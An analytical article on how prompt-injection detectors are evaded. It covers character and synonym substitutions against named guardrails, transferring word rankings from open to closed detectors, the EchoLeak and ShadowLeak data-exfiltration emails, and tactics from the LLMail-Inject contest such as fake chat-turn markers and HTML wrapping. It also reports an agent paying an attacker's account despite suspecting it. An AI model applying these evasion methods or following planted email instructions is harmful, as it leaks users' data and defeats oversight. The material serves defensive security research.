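Here *S(x)* is the set of possible splits and $p(s_i)$ is the probability the tokeniser assigns to piece $s_i$. Other tokenisers start from single characters or bytes and repeatedly join the pairs most common in their training text. The two methods can therefore split the same string differently, so a familiar word may reach the protected model whole but the detector in pieces.

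The difference in size between the two models also matters. Sometimes both receive fragments, but the protected model can often work out what they spell. It may have a thousand times as many parameters as the detector, and its training text included plenty of misspellings, odd formatting and foreign alphabets. *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection techniques, attributes this whole class of attack to the gap between what defences inspect and what the model can read. It finds that detectors often handle only plain, mostly English text, and that their training includes few encoded, misspelt or reworded examples.

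### Twelve character changes and eight word-substitution methods

*Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) examined whether other detectors share Prompt Guard's failure. The team, from the security company Mindgard and Lancaster University, tested six systems: Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, Meta's first Prompt Guard, Nvidia's NeMo Guard, Vijil's injection detector and both versions of ProtectAI's classifier. They altered 476 injection prompts in two ways.

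The first way is to change characters. The twelve kinds of change include swapping in look-alike letters from other alphabets and adding characters that take up no space on the screen. The second way is to change words, using eight programs from earlier research on fooling text classifiers. These programs look for the words that matter most to the detector and replace them with synonyms or misspellings that should keep the meaning.

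Vijil had the highest evasion rate for character changes, averaging 87.95 percent across the kinds of change. The table gives the average evasion rates for four other detectors, in percent.

| Detector | After character changes | After word changes |
|---|---:|---:|
| ProtectAI v1 | 77.32 | 95.18 |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 71.98 | 62.91 |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 70.44 | 2.76 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 20.26 | 67.87 |

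From ProtectAI's first version to its second, the evasion rate fell by about three quarters for character changes but by less than a third for word changes. Prompt Guard, by contrast, missed most texts with altered characters and caught nearly all those with altered words. Mindgard's *Outsmarting AI Guardrails with Invisible Characters and Adversarial Prompts* reports that no guardrail was consistently the best across all the types of attack.

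Robustness to one kind of change probably didn't bring robustness to the other because the two affect different parts of the text. A character change leaves the sentence's wording intact but breaks up its tokens. A detector can handle this if it was trained on broken tokens or if it cleans the text first, but neither helps it with synonyms. A word change leaves ordinary tokens in an ordinary sentence and removes only the particular words the detector relied on. To handle this, a detector has to use many features of the text, so that a few words can't decide the score. Such a detector can still fail on token fragments, which may contain none of the features it uses.

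Prompt Guard may also have scored 2.76 percent because it flags nearly every instruction. Such a detector is hard to evade with synonyms, because the reworded text is still an instruction. Meta dropped the broad injection label because it flagged too much, so the 2.76 percent is hard to interpret without a false-positive rate on ordinary text.

The averages also make the detectors look safer than they are, because an attacker doesn't pick a method at random. An average of 20 percent over twelve methods could come from one method that always works and eleven that work 13 percent of the time, and an attacker who found the one that always works could use only that. Hackett and colleagues report that evasion reached 100 percent in some cases.

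Running ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard together would stop many texts with only one kind of change, since each detector is strong where the other is weak. But an attacker can combine both kinds in one text, and the average rates don't measure how often such a text would get past both detectors. Two detectors also produce more false alarms than one. If each wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless texts, the pair flags up to 2 percent.

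### From an open detector to a closed one

Five of the six systems are models that the team could run and inspect themselves. Azure Prompt Shield runs on Microsoft's servers, and Mindgard treated it as a black box. A closed detector makes word substitution harder, because the attacker first needs to know which words matter. The usual way to find out is to remove each word in turn and see how much the score drops:

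$$I(w_i)=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $f(x)$ is the detector's score for the whole text, and $f(x_{\setminus i})$ is its score without word $w_i$. Ranking the words takes about one request per word, so roughly a hundred for a short email. Against a closed service this is slow and easy to notice, and it doesn't work if the service returns only a verdict, because most single deletions leave the verdict unchanged.

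Hackett and colleagues calculated the ranking on an open detector and used it to choose which words to change in attacks on a closed one. This got more of the attacks past the closed detector, probably because developers train detectors on similar attacks, often from the same public collections, so different detectors come to rely on some of the same words. This explanation is a guess for Azure, because Microsoft does not publish its training data.

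This weakens the argument by Jain and colleagues that companies can rely partly on keeping their filters secret. An operator who watches for failed attempts, as the NCSC's David C recommends, will also see fewer of them, because the attacker ranks the words in private. But the ranking shows only which words to change, not which replacements will get through, and an open detector is a poor guide if it relies on different cues from the target. Going by the table, Prompt Guard and ProtectAI v2 differ a good deal in what they respond to.

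### Whether the altered text still works

Hackett and colleagues say their altered attacks keep their "adversarial utility", but the reported evasion rates measure only whether the detector flagged each attack. The share of altered injections that a protected model would have carried out could be much lower, and would probably vary with the kind of change.

Language models still seem able to read text with spaces between the letters. Cisco states that they understand Priyanshu's altered prompts, although it gives no count. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested several models on instructions hidden in characters that don't appear on the screen. The models almost never followed these instructions unless they had tools, such as the ability to run code, or the prompt contained hints about decoding. Compliance was highest, at 69 to 100 percent, only with such hints, and an attacker who can only plant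 text in a web page can't add them to the user's prompt. Some of the changes that get past a detector most easily may therefore do little to a plain chatbot, but hidden text is more dangerous to agents because they have tools.

A model can also read an instruction without obeying it. In *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), models recognised phrases disguised by replacing letters with digits, but did not act on them when the task was to analyse the text. A word-substitution program may weaken a command by replacing the words that make the text look like one.

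### What has changed since

The results apply to particular versions, and some are older than the paper. Microsoft received the disclosure in June 2024, according to Mindgard's *Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield Guardrail Evasion* (2024), and ProtectAI received one in March 2025, according to Mindgard's *Protect AI Jailbreak and Prompt Injection Guardrail Evasion* (2025). At its Build conference in 2025, Microsoft announced Spotlighting, an addition to Prompt Shields that distinguishes trusted from untrusted input. It could help against injections in documents and emails, but it isn't specifically a fix for altered characters. Nobody seems to have published a retest of the Azure, ProtectAI, Vijil or NeMo detectors against the same changes, so they may do better now.

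Claremont Graduate University (2025) recounts how the security team at Trendyol, a large Turkish online retailer, got past LlamaFirewall, a newer Meta toolkit that includes Prompt Guard 2. One method that worked was writing in Turkish, which isn't among the eight languages in which Meta says it evaluated Prompt Guard 2.

Some developers now train detectors on altered text from the start. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a detector trained on eight kinds of alteration, such as random capitals and inserted symbols. Five of the eight kinds in its test were also used in training. The other three (all lower case, all upper case and an informal rewrite) are mild compared with broken-up words. The test can show that the training worked for the alterations it includes, but it gives little evidence about ones the developers didn't think of.

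### Normalising the text before the check

The most direct defence against character changes is normalisation, which converts different ways of writing the same thing into one standard form before the detector runs. It is fast and needs no retraining. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web content, found that Unicode normalisation added less than 0.5 percent to processing time.

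Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, defines several normal forms. The strictest common one, NFKC, replaces decorative and full-width letters with plain ones and joins a letter and a separate accent into a single character. But NFKC does not turn a Cyrillic letter into the Latin one it resembles. *Stringalign* (2026) explains that such pairs have no common normal form and that Unicode lists them separately as "confusables". A defender therefore also needs a table of look-alikes and a rule that deletes invisible characters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) combines all of these in a detector of AI-written text, and also collapses repeated spaces. It works best when the developer normalises only the texts to be checked, because normalising the training texts too removes altered examples the detector could have learned from.

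The best measurements of cleaning come from the same neighbouring field, the detection of AI-written text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested nine detectors before and after cleaning the text. Invisible characters had raised one detector's false-positive rate on human writing to 98.5 percent, and cleaning brought it back to 1.0 percent. For texts with look-alike letters, cleaning restored detection to between 86 and 104 percent of its original level. For texts with extra spaces, replacing each group of spaces with a single space restored detection to between 90 and 100 percent of its original level for all nine detectors.

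*Attacking Only Half the Data* concludes that a high evasion rate for such changes measures whether anyone cleaned the text rather than how good the detector is. This is a fair objection to reading the character column in Hackett's table as a ranking of classifiers. Still, a customer who installs a guardrail gets whatever cleaning the developer built in, and for the products in Hackett's table it was evidently not enough. AI-text detectors also look for different things than injection detectors do, so injection detectors might recover less from cleaning.

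Collapsing each run of spaces into one doesn't undo Priyanshu's change. In "l u n c h  a t  n o o n", the wider gaps show where the words end, and collapsing them removes that information. Prompt Guard 2 strips all the spaces, which gives "lunchatnoon", and relies on the tokeniser to find the words again. If the tokeniser finds the wrong words, the detector and the protected model are again reading different texts.

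Normalisation also has a cost for harmless text, especially outside English:

- *Reverse CAPTCHA* warns that deleting every zero-width character can damage Indic scripts and some emoji, which use them legitimately. It recommends removing only the patterns that carry hidden text.
- A table that maps Cyrillic letters to Latin ones turns a Russian word into a mixture of two alphabets. A longer table isn't necessarily better, either. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Unicode's full list reversed 98.0 percent of the substituted characters, compared with 61.8 percent for a shorter, selected list. Yet it failed to restore detection, and it raised false positives on unaltered human text for four of the nine detectors. The short list raised them for none.
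- Removing accents merges words that differ only in them. The French *pêche* (peach) and *péché* (sin) both become *peche*.
- NFKC turns a superscript or subscript digit into an ordinary one, so 2⁵, which is 32, becomes 25. *Data interference* (2025) notes that this loss of meaning is why such forms are known as "destructive".

Collapsing spaces can break program code, because in some languages the indentation is part of the program. But if the developer exempts code for this reason, attackers can hide altered characters there. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* reports that look-alike characters can survive normalisation inside code blocks.

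A developer can avoid most of the damage by normalising a copy for the detector and giving the main model the original. Normalisation errors can then cause wrong verdicts, but they don't spoil the text the model reads. However, the two programs again receive different texts, and anything the normaliser deletes from the copy is still in the original. *Unvalidated Trust* recommends comparing the raw text with the normalised one, and keeping the detector's tokeniser in line with the model's. A large difference between the two versions is suspicious, at least in a language where normalisation barely changes ordinary text. *Broken-Token* (2025) uses a similar signal, the number of characters per token, which drops when a tokeniser has to build words out of fragments. Languages that the tokeniser handles badly would presumably score low too.

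Even a thorough normaliser covers only the changes its developer listed. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) examined a scanner for AI agents that make payments. The scanner caught look-alike letters, zero-width characters and full-width letters. It missed instructions in Base64, an encoding that rewrites data as plain letters and digits, and only partly caught instructions split across several fields. Its developers can add a Base64 decoder, but they would have to foresee every other encoding too. They had not tested encodings nested inside one another. On 50 harmless texts, the false alarms came mainly from Hebrew policy text, code blocks with payment terms and numbered tutorials, with two false alarms from each.

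None of this affects word changes. Normalisation works because a disguised letter has a correct plain form. A synonym in ordinary spelling is already in its plain form, so the normaliser returns the sentence unchanged, and the number of characters per token looks normal too. To undo the change, a program would have to map every wording of a request to a single one. Munirathinam's synonym table was a small attempt at this, and it failed once the attacker took it into account.

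## EchoLeak: an injection worded as an ordinary email

The word-substitution programs in Hackett's tests started from known injections and replaced the words that gave them away. An attacker can also write an injection that reads like office mail from the start. Researchers at Aim Labs, Aim Security's research arm, did this in early 2025 against Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Their email got past Microsoft's injection detector and could make Copilot send a company's internal data to an outsider. They named the vulnerability EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

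### What Copilot could read and leak

When an employee asked Copilot a question, it first searched the employee's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, the organisation's internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). It then put the passages it found, along with the question, into the prompt of a language model, which was GPT-4 at the time. Only employees could use Copilot, but anyone could email an employee, and Copilot searched those emails too.

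The attack began with an email to an employee from outside the organization. When the employee later asked Copilot about a topic the email seemed to cover, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email then made the model put sensitive details from those documents into its answer, in a form that sent them to the attacker. To get the data out, the attack also relied on weaknesses in how Copilot handled links and images and in which web addresses it trusted. Another weakness let the attacker keep the email out of the sources Copilot cited.

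Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The employee did have to use Copilot at some point, which Reddy and Gujral (2025) list as an assumption in their academic case study, *EchoLeak*.

According to Ravia, the attack could leak anything in the model's context, including the chat history, the files and messages Copilot had retrieved, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. Copilot retrieves only what seems relevant to a question, so an attacker couldn't have copied a whole mailbox at once, but they could have asked for the most sensitive item available each time.

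### Five months from report to repair

Adir Gruss, Aim Security's chief technology officer, told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that his team spent about three months learning how Copilot worked, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. He said Microsoft tried a fix in April but discovered related problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full fix to the same month. Gruss considered five months very long for such a repair. He attributed part of the delay to the problem being new, which meant Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain the problem to them.

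Aim and Microsoft made the flaw public on 11 June 2025. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gives 7.5. Both rate the threat to confidential data as high, but Microsoft also counts a small risk that an attacker could alter data and an effect beyond the vulnerable component (GCVE, 2025).

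Microsoft said in its disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and Aim knew of no affected customers. Outsiders can't easily check this, because a victim would have noticed very little and Microsoft presumably holds most of the relevant records. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that the default configuration had left most organisations at risk until shortly before the disclosure.

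Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It was real in that it worked on a commercial product, but the only known attackers were the researchers. Earlier attacks had already made chatbots leak data, but Ravia makes the narrower claim that they needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or could leak only certain data.

### An email that never mentions an AI

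Copilot screened incoming text with a classifier for cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA), Microsoft's term for injections in documents and emails. Ravia reports that the researchers bypassed the classifier easily. They worded the instructions as if they were meant for the email's recipient and never mentioned AI, assistants or Copilot.

Suppose that most of the injected examples in a classifier's training set name an assistant, tell it to disregard earlier instructions or refer to a system prompt. Ordinary email rarely does any of this, so training gives these features a large weight. A request in general is a poor sign of injection, because business emails and many of the harmless training examples also ask the reader to send a file, update a record or keep something confidential. An email that makes requests without addressing an AI therefore has few of the features that raise the score.

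Addressing the instructions to the recipient instead of Copilot affects the main model much less than it affects the detector. Copilot works for the recipient, in their mailbox and with their permissions, so it can do many of the things a colleague might ask the recipient to do. The email also reaches the model in the same string as the recipient's question, so the model can treat requests addressed to the recipient as requests to itself.

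Ordinary, plainly spelt prose gives normalisation little to change and perplexity filters little to flag. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 looks only for attempts to override earlier instructions, and the attack in this email worked without one.

Ravia blames a shortage of good training data. Injections can vary so much in topic, tone and language that a classifier needs a great many realistic examples. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) describes the company's commercial detector, Prompt Shields, as a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages and continually updated. If Copilot's classifier was trained on similar material, an unfamiliar style of attack could well have got past it, but Microsoft doesn't state whether that classifier is Prompt Shields.

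This account of the failure is plausible but untested. Reddy and Gujral say the classifier would have flagged a blunt version of the email that named Copilot. But they ran no experiments and used only public information, and Aim's report doesn't compare the two versions. To isolate the effect of the addressee, someone would have to run the same request through the classifier twice, worded once as a request to Copilot and once as a request to the employee.

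### OpenAI's comparison with social engineering

Social engineering means getting into a system by deceiving the people who use it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) reports that the most effective real attacks on its systems increasingly resemble social engineering. Early attackers could edit a Wikipedia article to include direct instructions to AI agents, and models not trained against this often followed them. As models became harder to fool this way, attackers added pretexts, such as a business process that supposedly required the action.

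OpenAI concludes that what it calls "AI firewalling", a classifier between the agent and the outside world, doesn't usually catch fully developed attacks of this kind. The classifier would have to recognise a lie, often without the facts needed to check it. For example, an email can claim that the recipient requested some documents last Thursday. The claim reads the same whether or not it is true, so a classifier that sees only the email can't tell whether the request was made.

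*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) similarly distinguishes coercive from exploitative injections. Coercive injections claim authority over the model, such as by posing as a system alert, and a detector can in principle look for such language. Exploitative injections imitate the data the agent expects. In one test, GPT-5 had to read a bill, and the injection posed as the payment instructions. GPT-5 remarked that the account number didn't look standard and asked for confirmation, but it still used the attacker's details.

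OpenAI gives the example of a malicious email about a company restructuring, an attack that outside researchers reported to it in 2025. In testing, the attack worked 50 percent of the time with one prompt, in which the user asked ChatGPT to do deep research on the day's emails and to read every source that might have information about a new-employee process. This prompt favoured the attacker because the malicious email was about employee records. OpenAI doesn't give the number of trials or the model version.

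The same email and user prompt appear in work by the security company Radware, which had attacked ChatGPT's research agent, Deep Research, while it had access to Gmail and the web. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) reports a success rate of roughly half for a simple version of the email and considerably higher for a more urgent and official-looking one. Radware claims 100 percent for its final version in repeated tests, again without giving the number of tests. The text OpenAI prints resembles the refined versions, so it isn't clear which version the 50 percent refers to. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in early August 2025, so neither figure applies to the current ChatGPT.

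The 50 percent is the attack's success rate against the agent. OpenAI gives no figure for how often a detector would miss the email. Unlike Aim's email, this email refers several times to the reader's "assistant tool", so a classifier trained on text addressed to an AI would have had more to find in it.

Radware's tests support OpenAI's account of how attacks have changed. In its first attempts, Radware asked for the data directly, and the agent refused. The attack succeeded only after Radware added a business pretext and other refinements. OpenAI says that most attacks it knows of on ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. Its claim about social engineering concerns the most effective attacks, which may be a small share of all attempts.

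### A better classifier and an honest email

EchoLeak may show only that the classifier was badly trained. Ravia partly agrees, calling detection of the email "inherently difficult (though not completely unattainable)". The email also had a fairly obvious flaw, since it came from outside the organisation yet asked for the most sensitive information in other documents and messages. Ravia considers this the attack's main warning sign, and few honest correspondents would word a request that way. Aim sells protection based on this finding, so it benefits if the sign is useful, but a classifier trained on a few hundred such emails would quite likely have caught this one.

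Developers can produce training examples of this sort in bulk. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) has a language model rewrite known injections in many styles while keeping the requested action the same. This should make a classifier depend less on stock phrases. But the rewriting rules forbid harmless-looking sentences that would help the injection blend into the surrounding document, so the new examples vary more in how the instruction is worded than in how it is hidden.

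A careful attacker would remove the flaw in Aim's email and ask for something that people ask for every day. Suppose an outside auditor writes to a finance manager, requests the signed contracts for a building project by Friday, gives the address of an upload page and asks the manager to keep the matter confidential. An attacker sends the same email with a different upload address. The text shows no other difference, and the manager may never have seen the auditor's real address. The information that would separate the two emails is elsewhere:

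| Question | Where to find the answer | Auditor's email | Attacker's email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the auditor send it? | The mail server's checks on the sender, and the company's list of contacts | Yes | No, unless the attacker controls the auditor's account |
| Is there an audit of this project? | The finance department's records | Yes | Perhaps, if the attacker has done some research |
| Who runs the upload page? | Contact details the auditor confirmed earlier | The auditor | The attacker |

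More training on email text can't supply these answers. If the company receives 500 requests like this in a year and one is an attack, a classifier that can't tell them apart either lets the attack through or blocks the 499 honest requests along with it. If a developer adds many such attacks to the training set without as many similar honest requests, the classifier will become more likely to block the honest ones. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) warns that tests can miss this problem if their harmless examples don't resemble attacks.

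A proper test of the objection would use pairs of honest and malicious emails. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) gives rules for generating such pairs in settings like invoices, IT access requests and contract reviews. The two emails must match in tone and structure, and their lengths may differ by at most 15 words. Neither may mention models, prompts or instructions, and the malicious one should be able to fool a careful human reader. Most of AgentDojo's attacks openly address the model, so we can't tell from the scores in Liu's study of fifteen detectors how well those detectors would do on such pairs.

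Some detectors do read more than the incoming text. *AlignSentinel* (2026) argues that existing detectors tend to flag any instruction, including harmless ones that fit the user's task. Its detector reads the text together with the higher-priority instruction, such as the user's request, and classifies the text as containing instructions that fit the request, instructions that conflict with it, or no instructions.

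This would help with EchoLeak. An employee who asks Copilot about the parental leave policy hasn't asked it to collect confidential data for anyone, so the email's instructions conflict with the request. The same reasoning applies to the auditor's email, even though it is genuine. If the manager only wants a summary of the morning's mail, Copilot should report the auditor's request without sending the contracts.

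But if the manager tells Copilot to give the auditors whatever they need, both emails fit the request, and the system has to check the sender and the upload address to tell them apart. Bills raise the same problem. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) compares an honest bill that asks for a bank transfer with a bill containing an attack. The attack also asks for the name of the user's music streaming service, which no real bill would. An attacker who changed only the account number would leave no such clue, and the agent would have to compare that number with the supplier's real one, taken from an earlier payment or a phone call.

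Even the sender's identity isn't always enough. If the attacker has taken over the auditor's account, the email will pass the mail server's checks, and only the upload address will be wrong. Ravia's rule that mail from outside shouldn't reach internal data without the user's explicit consent still covers this case, because it applies to every outside sender. The rule requires a record of where each text came from, which the system can make when the email arrives.

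Microsoft seems to have moved in this direction. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that its patches included options to keep external messages out of Copilot's answers in some settings. Microsoft also writes that it tries to limit what a successful injection can do and doesn't rely on blocking every one. Excluding external mail would have stopped Aim's email however Aim had worded it, but Copilot would also have missed the genuine auditor's request.

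## LLMail-Inject: a public contest against known defences

While Aim Labs was working on EchoLeak, Microsoft was offering prizes to anyone who could attack a simulated email assistant in much the same way. The contest, LLMail-Inject, ran from 9 December 2024 to February 2025, and Microsoft organised it with researchers from ETH Zurich and the Institute of Science and Technology Austria. Contestants knew which defence they faced and could keep rewriting an email until it worked, so the contest tested detectors against adaptive attackers on a scale that a single research team could hardly match.

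### Forty levels of one mailbox

A contestant wrote the subject and body of one email to an imaginary user. The user then asked the assistant an ordinary question about the mailbox. The contestant won the level if the assistant called its tool for sending email, which the user had not asked it to do.

Microsoft set up four scenarios. In the first, the user asked for a summary of the two latest emails, and in the second, the ten latest. In both, the assistant was certain to read the attacker's email. In the third, the user asked about a particular topic, and a search component chose which emails the model would see, so the attacker's email also had to look relevant. The fourth, which is the closest to EchoLeak, worked like the third, but the contestant also had to get sensitive data out of the mailbox.

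Each scenario came with two models. Phi-3-medium is an open model that contestants could download and study. GPT-4o-mini is a closed one that OpenAI had trained to give the operator's instructions priority over text from elsewhere. Each model came with five defences, which Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) describes:

- Prompt Shields, Microsoft's trained classifier, looks for injections in the incoming text. The announcement spells it "PromptShield", but it has nothing to do with the detector by Jacob and colleagues.
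- An LLM judge does the same job without special training.
- TaskTracker reads the protected model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, once after the user's question and again after the emails. A simple classifier decides from the difference whether the model has drifted from the user's task.
- Spotlighting flags nothing. It marks the emails as data, for example with delimiters, with a special token before every token of the email, or by encoding the whole text in Base64, in the hope that the model won't take orders from them.
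- The last defence combines the other four, and a single email has to get past all of them.

Four scenarios, two models and five defences make 40 levels, which contestants could try in any order.

### What contestants could see

After each entry, a contestant learned whether the search had retrieved the email, whether a detector had caught it and whether the model had called a tool. Contestants did not see the detector's score or the model's reply. The organisers also kept the name of the email tool secret and deleted it from incoming emails, so nobody could paste in a finished command.

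This is verdict-only access, but the separate signals are more useful to an attacker than a single pass or fail, because an email that the detector passes and the model ignores needs different changes from one that the detector stops.

A real attacker may know less about the defence than the contestants did, and might not learn whether a detector caught the email. But the overall winner, who competed as 0xSombra, pointed out that a real attacker would first test on his own account and read the replies there. The contest also fixed the random seed that the models used when choosing their words, so an email that worked once should work again under the same conditions. Against a product without a fixed seed, the same email might succeed only some of the time.

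The rules limited each team to one entry a minute and banned automated participation, even though Microsoft provided an API for submitting entries. The results therefore mostly reflect people writing and revising text. Software that searches for weaknesses might have done better, or at least tried more variants.

### Every defence fell to the leading teams

By the end of the first stage, 621 people had registered and made 370,724 attempts, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025). Microsoft counted 224 teams, while the organisers' later paper, *LLMail-Inject* (2025), gives 292. Either way, the average team made well over a thousand attempts.

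The top two teams each solved 36 of the 40 levels, and the next two each solved 35. Each of the five defences (Prompt Shields, the judge, TaskTracker, Spotlighting and the combined defence) guarded eight levels, one for every pairing of a scenario with a model. The top two teams each left only four levels unsolved, so even if one defence guarded all four, they still beat it on its other four levels. The next two teams each left five unsolved, so they beat every defence on at least three levels.

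Some levels were much harder than others. The contest was due to close on 20 January, but the rules allowed an extension if at least four levels had each been solved by fewer than four teams, and it ran into February. If the organisers followed this rule, at least a tenth of the levels were still unsolved by nearly all teams after six weeks.

The combined levels seem the most likely to have gone unsolved, since any email that gets past all three detectors would also get past each one alone. Microsoft's announcement doesn't name the levels that the winners failed to solve, though, and the scenario may have mattered as much as the defence. In the fourth scenario, an attacker had to get the email retrieved and the data out, however weak the detector was.

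The scoring also affected where people spent their time. The team that solved a level in place *i* (counting the first as 0), when *n* teams solved it in all, received

$$\max(30000,\ 40000\times 0.95^{i})\times 0.85^{n}$$

points. The first team to solve a level was left with 34,000 points if nobody else solved it, but only about 7,900 if ten teams did. This rewarded strong teams for working on levels that most others had failed. A weaker team had more reason to collect easy levels, so the number of teams that solved a level partly depends on how many seriously tried.

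A solved level also means only that one email worked, so solving 36 levels out of 40 isn't an attack success rate of 90 percent. The team could have failed with 99 percent of its emails, though this hardly matters for an attacker who can retry freely.

### What a second detector adds

Suppose two detectors each miss 10 percent of attacks. If their errors are independent, the second also misses 10 percent of what the first let through, and together they miss 1 percent. If they err on exactly the same texts, the second adds nothing and the pair still misses 10 percent. For two detectors with the same miss rate *m*, the general formula is

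$$P(\text{both miss})=m^2+\rho\,m(1-m)$$

Here *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. (It can also be negative, if each detector tends to catch what the other misses.)

Adding a second detector can reduce misses but can also increase false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless texts, the pair flags 1.99 percent when those errors are independent and 1 percent when both detectors flag the same texts. The table assumes that misses and false alarms are correlated to the same degree.

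| Correlation between the detectors' errors | Attacks that both miss | Average attempts per success | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0% | 100 | 1.99% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 18 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10 | 1.0% |

The two correlations can differ, however. In the worst case, the detectors miss the same attacks but raise false alarms on different texts, so the developer gets twice the false alarms and no extra protection.

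A third detector of the same kind, with independent errors, would cut the misses to 0.1 percent and raise the false alarms to about 3 percent. To keep the combined false-alarm rate at 1 percent, the developer would have to raise the thresholds until each detector flagged only about 0.33 percent of harmless texts, and each would then miss more attacks. Stacking therefore improves detection less than one would expect from multiplying the original miss rates, even with independent errors.

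If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, an attacker who sends unrelated attempts needs 1,000 on average, which takes about 17 hours at one a minute. Contest teams had more than two months and could learn from each failure. The winners' success against the combined defence is therefore about as consistent with the defences making independent errors as with their making identical ones. Whether the errors are independent would matter more outside the contest, where a thousand odd emails to the same employee ought to attract attention, unless the attacker can rehearse on their own account.

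A later experiment with emails from the contest gives a better idea of how far detectors' errors overlap. Munirathinam ran his own open-source tool on 1,000 emails from the first stage. Its hand-written patterns missed 22 of them, and the synonym detector he then added caught two of those 22.

The two detectors probably missed mostly the same emails. If their errors were independent, the synonym detector would catch about the same share of all 1,000 emails as of the 22, which is only 9 percent. That seems unlikely, because it caught nearly all the openly worded attacks in his other test, and he describes the contest emails as mostly attacks of that type.

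Their false alarms overlapped much less. On NotInject's 339 harmless prompts, the patterns alone flagged three, and both detectors together flagged 13. The second detector added two detections in 1,000 attacks and ten false alarms in 339 harmless prompts, which is close to the worst case above.

Adding the synonym table helped more on deepset's prompts. The patterns alone caught 1 of 60 attacks, while the two detectors together caught 14, with no new false alarms on 56 harmless prompts. Many of those attacks are paraphrases, which the patterns miss and the synonym table was built to recognise. A second detector seems to help when it responds to features of the text that the first can't detect.

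By that standard, the contest's combination was fairly well chosen, because TaskTracker reads activations while Prompt Shields and the judge read text. Munirathinam's two detectors both look for the wording of known attacks, so their errors probably overlap more than the errors of the contest's defences did. He was also testing his own tool, and 22 missed emails is a small sample.

Adaptive attackers are another reason to expect the detectors' misses to overlap. The independence calculation applies to an attack drawn at random from a fixed list. A contestant instead keeps changing one email until no detector flags it, and so ends up with text that they all miss. Stacking detectors can make this search longer, especially if a change that gets past one detector triggers another, but it doesn't make the final email less effective.

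### How the entries changed

Microsoft asked the leading teams about their methods. 0xSombra, who competed alone, found it more effective to start with short prompts and build them up than to start with long, elaborate ones. The second-placed team, from the security company Trend Micro, had experience building injection detectors, and this experience helped most in the early stages. The team later gained ground by adapting its emails to how each of the two models distributes its attention over a text. These adaptations targeted the model, and a detector's score would not reflect them.

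Tsun-Han Chiang, also from Trend Micro, came fourth. He found that the models were more likely to follow his instructions when he imitated the special markers that separate the turns of a chat, but the LLM judge detected these markers. He switched to HTML, the formatting language of web pages, where similar symbols are normal, and also tried other languages and random insertions and deletions of characters. The judge did make the attack harder, because Chiang had to replace the technique that worked best on the model.

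Tran Huu Bach, who came third with 35 levels solved, called the contest beginner-friendly and said he approached it as a puzzle. His account suggests that people don't need to be specialists to get past a detector, although someone who solves 35 levels is not a typical beginner.

On 13 March 2025, Microsoft opened a second stage with two of the first stage's scenarios and stronger defences. It added a blocklist meant to stop emails that had succeeded in the first stage, along with paraphrases of them. It also cleaned the input, rewrote the judge's instructions, installed the latest Prompt Shields and moved TaskTracker to newer models. It changed the system prompt and the user's question to discourage the assistant from following instructions in emails. Because Microsoft made these changes together, comparing the two stages can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

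Both stages used small models, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-3-medium, which are now old. A stronger model might ignore many of the winning emails, which would lower the attack success rate. It would not improve Prompt Shields, which classifies emails independently of the model behind it. However, real attackers might work harder than the contestants did. The winner of the first stage received 4,000 dollars for solving 36 levels, and a criminal targeting a company's mailbox could expect to gain far more.

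### A large dataset of mostly obvious attacks

The organisers published the entries from both stages, more than 460,000 in total, of which 208,095 are unique. Researchers now use the collection to test new detectors.

Munirathinam's patterns caught 978 of his 1,000 emails, or 97.8 percent, even though the leading teams in the contest beat every defence. The dataset includes failed attempts and first drafts, and he finds that it consists mainly of direct orders to override earlier instructions, which pattern lists are designed to catch. On three other collections, the same patterns caught about 92 percent of such open attacks but only about 37 percent of subtler ones that lack the usual wording. He considers the contest dataset more useful for checking whether a detector copes with variation than for measuring improvements to the detector.

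If his sample is representative, the 2.2 percent that his tool missed would be about 8,000 entries from the first stage. An attacker needs only one of these to also work on the model. The sample contains no harmless emails, so the tool's perfect precision on it was guaranteed.

Researchers can also make the test easier through their choice of emails. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026), which presents a detector that uses numerical summaries of meaning, keeps only unique English emails that contain the word "system". The filter is meant to capture attempts to reveal the system prompt, but the contest's goal was to make the assistant send an email. It removes any attack that reads like office mail and has no reason to use the word. It also removes all emails in other languages, which were one of the variations Chiang tried.

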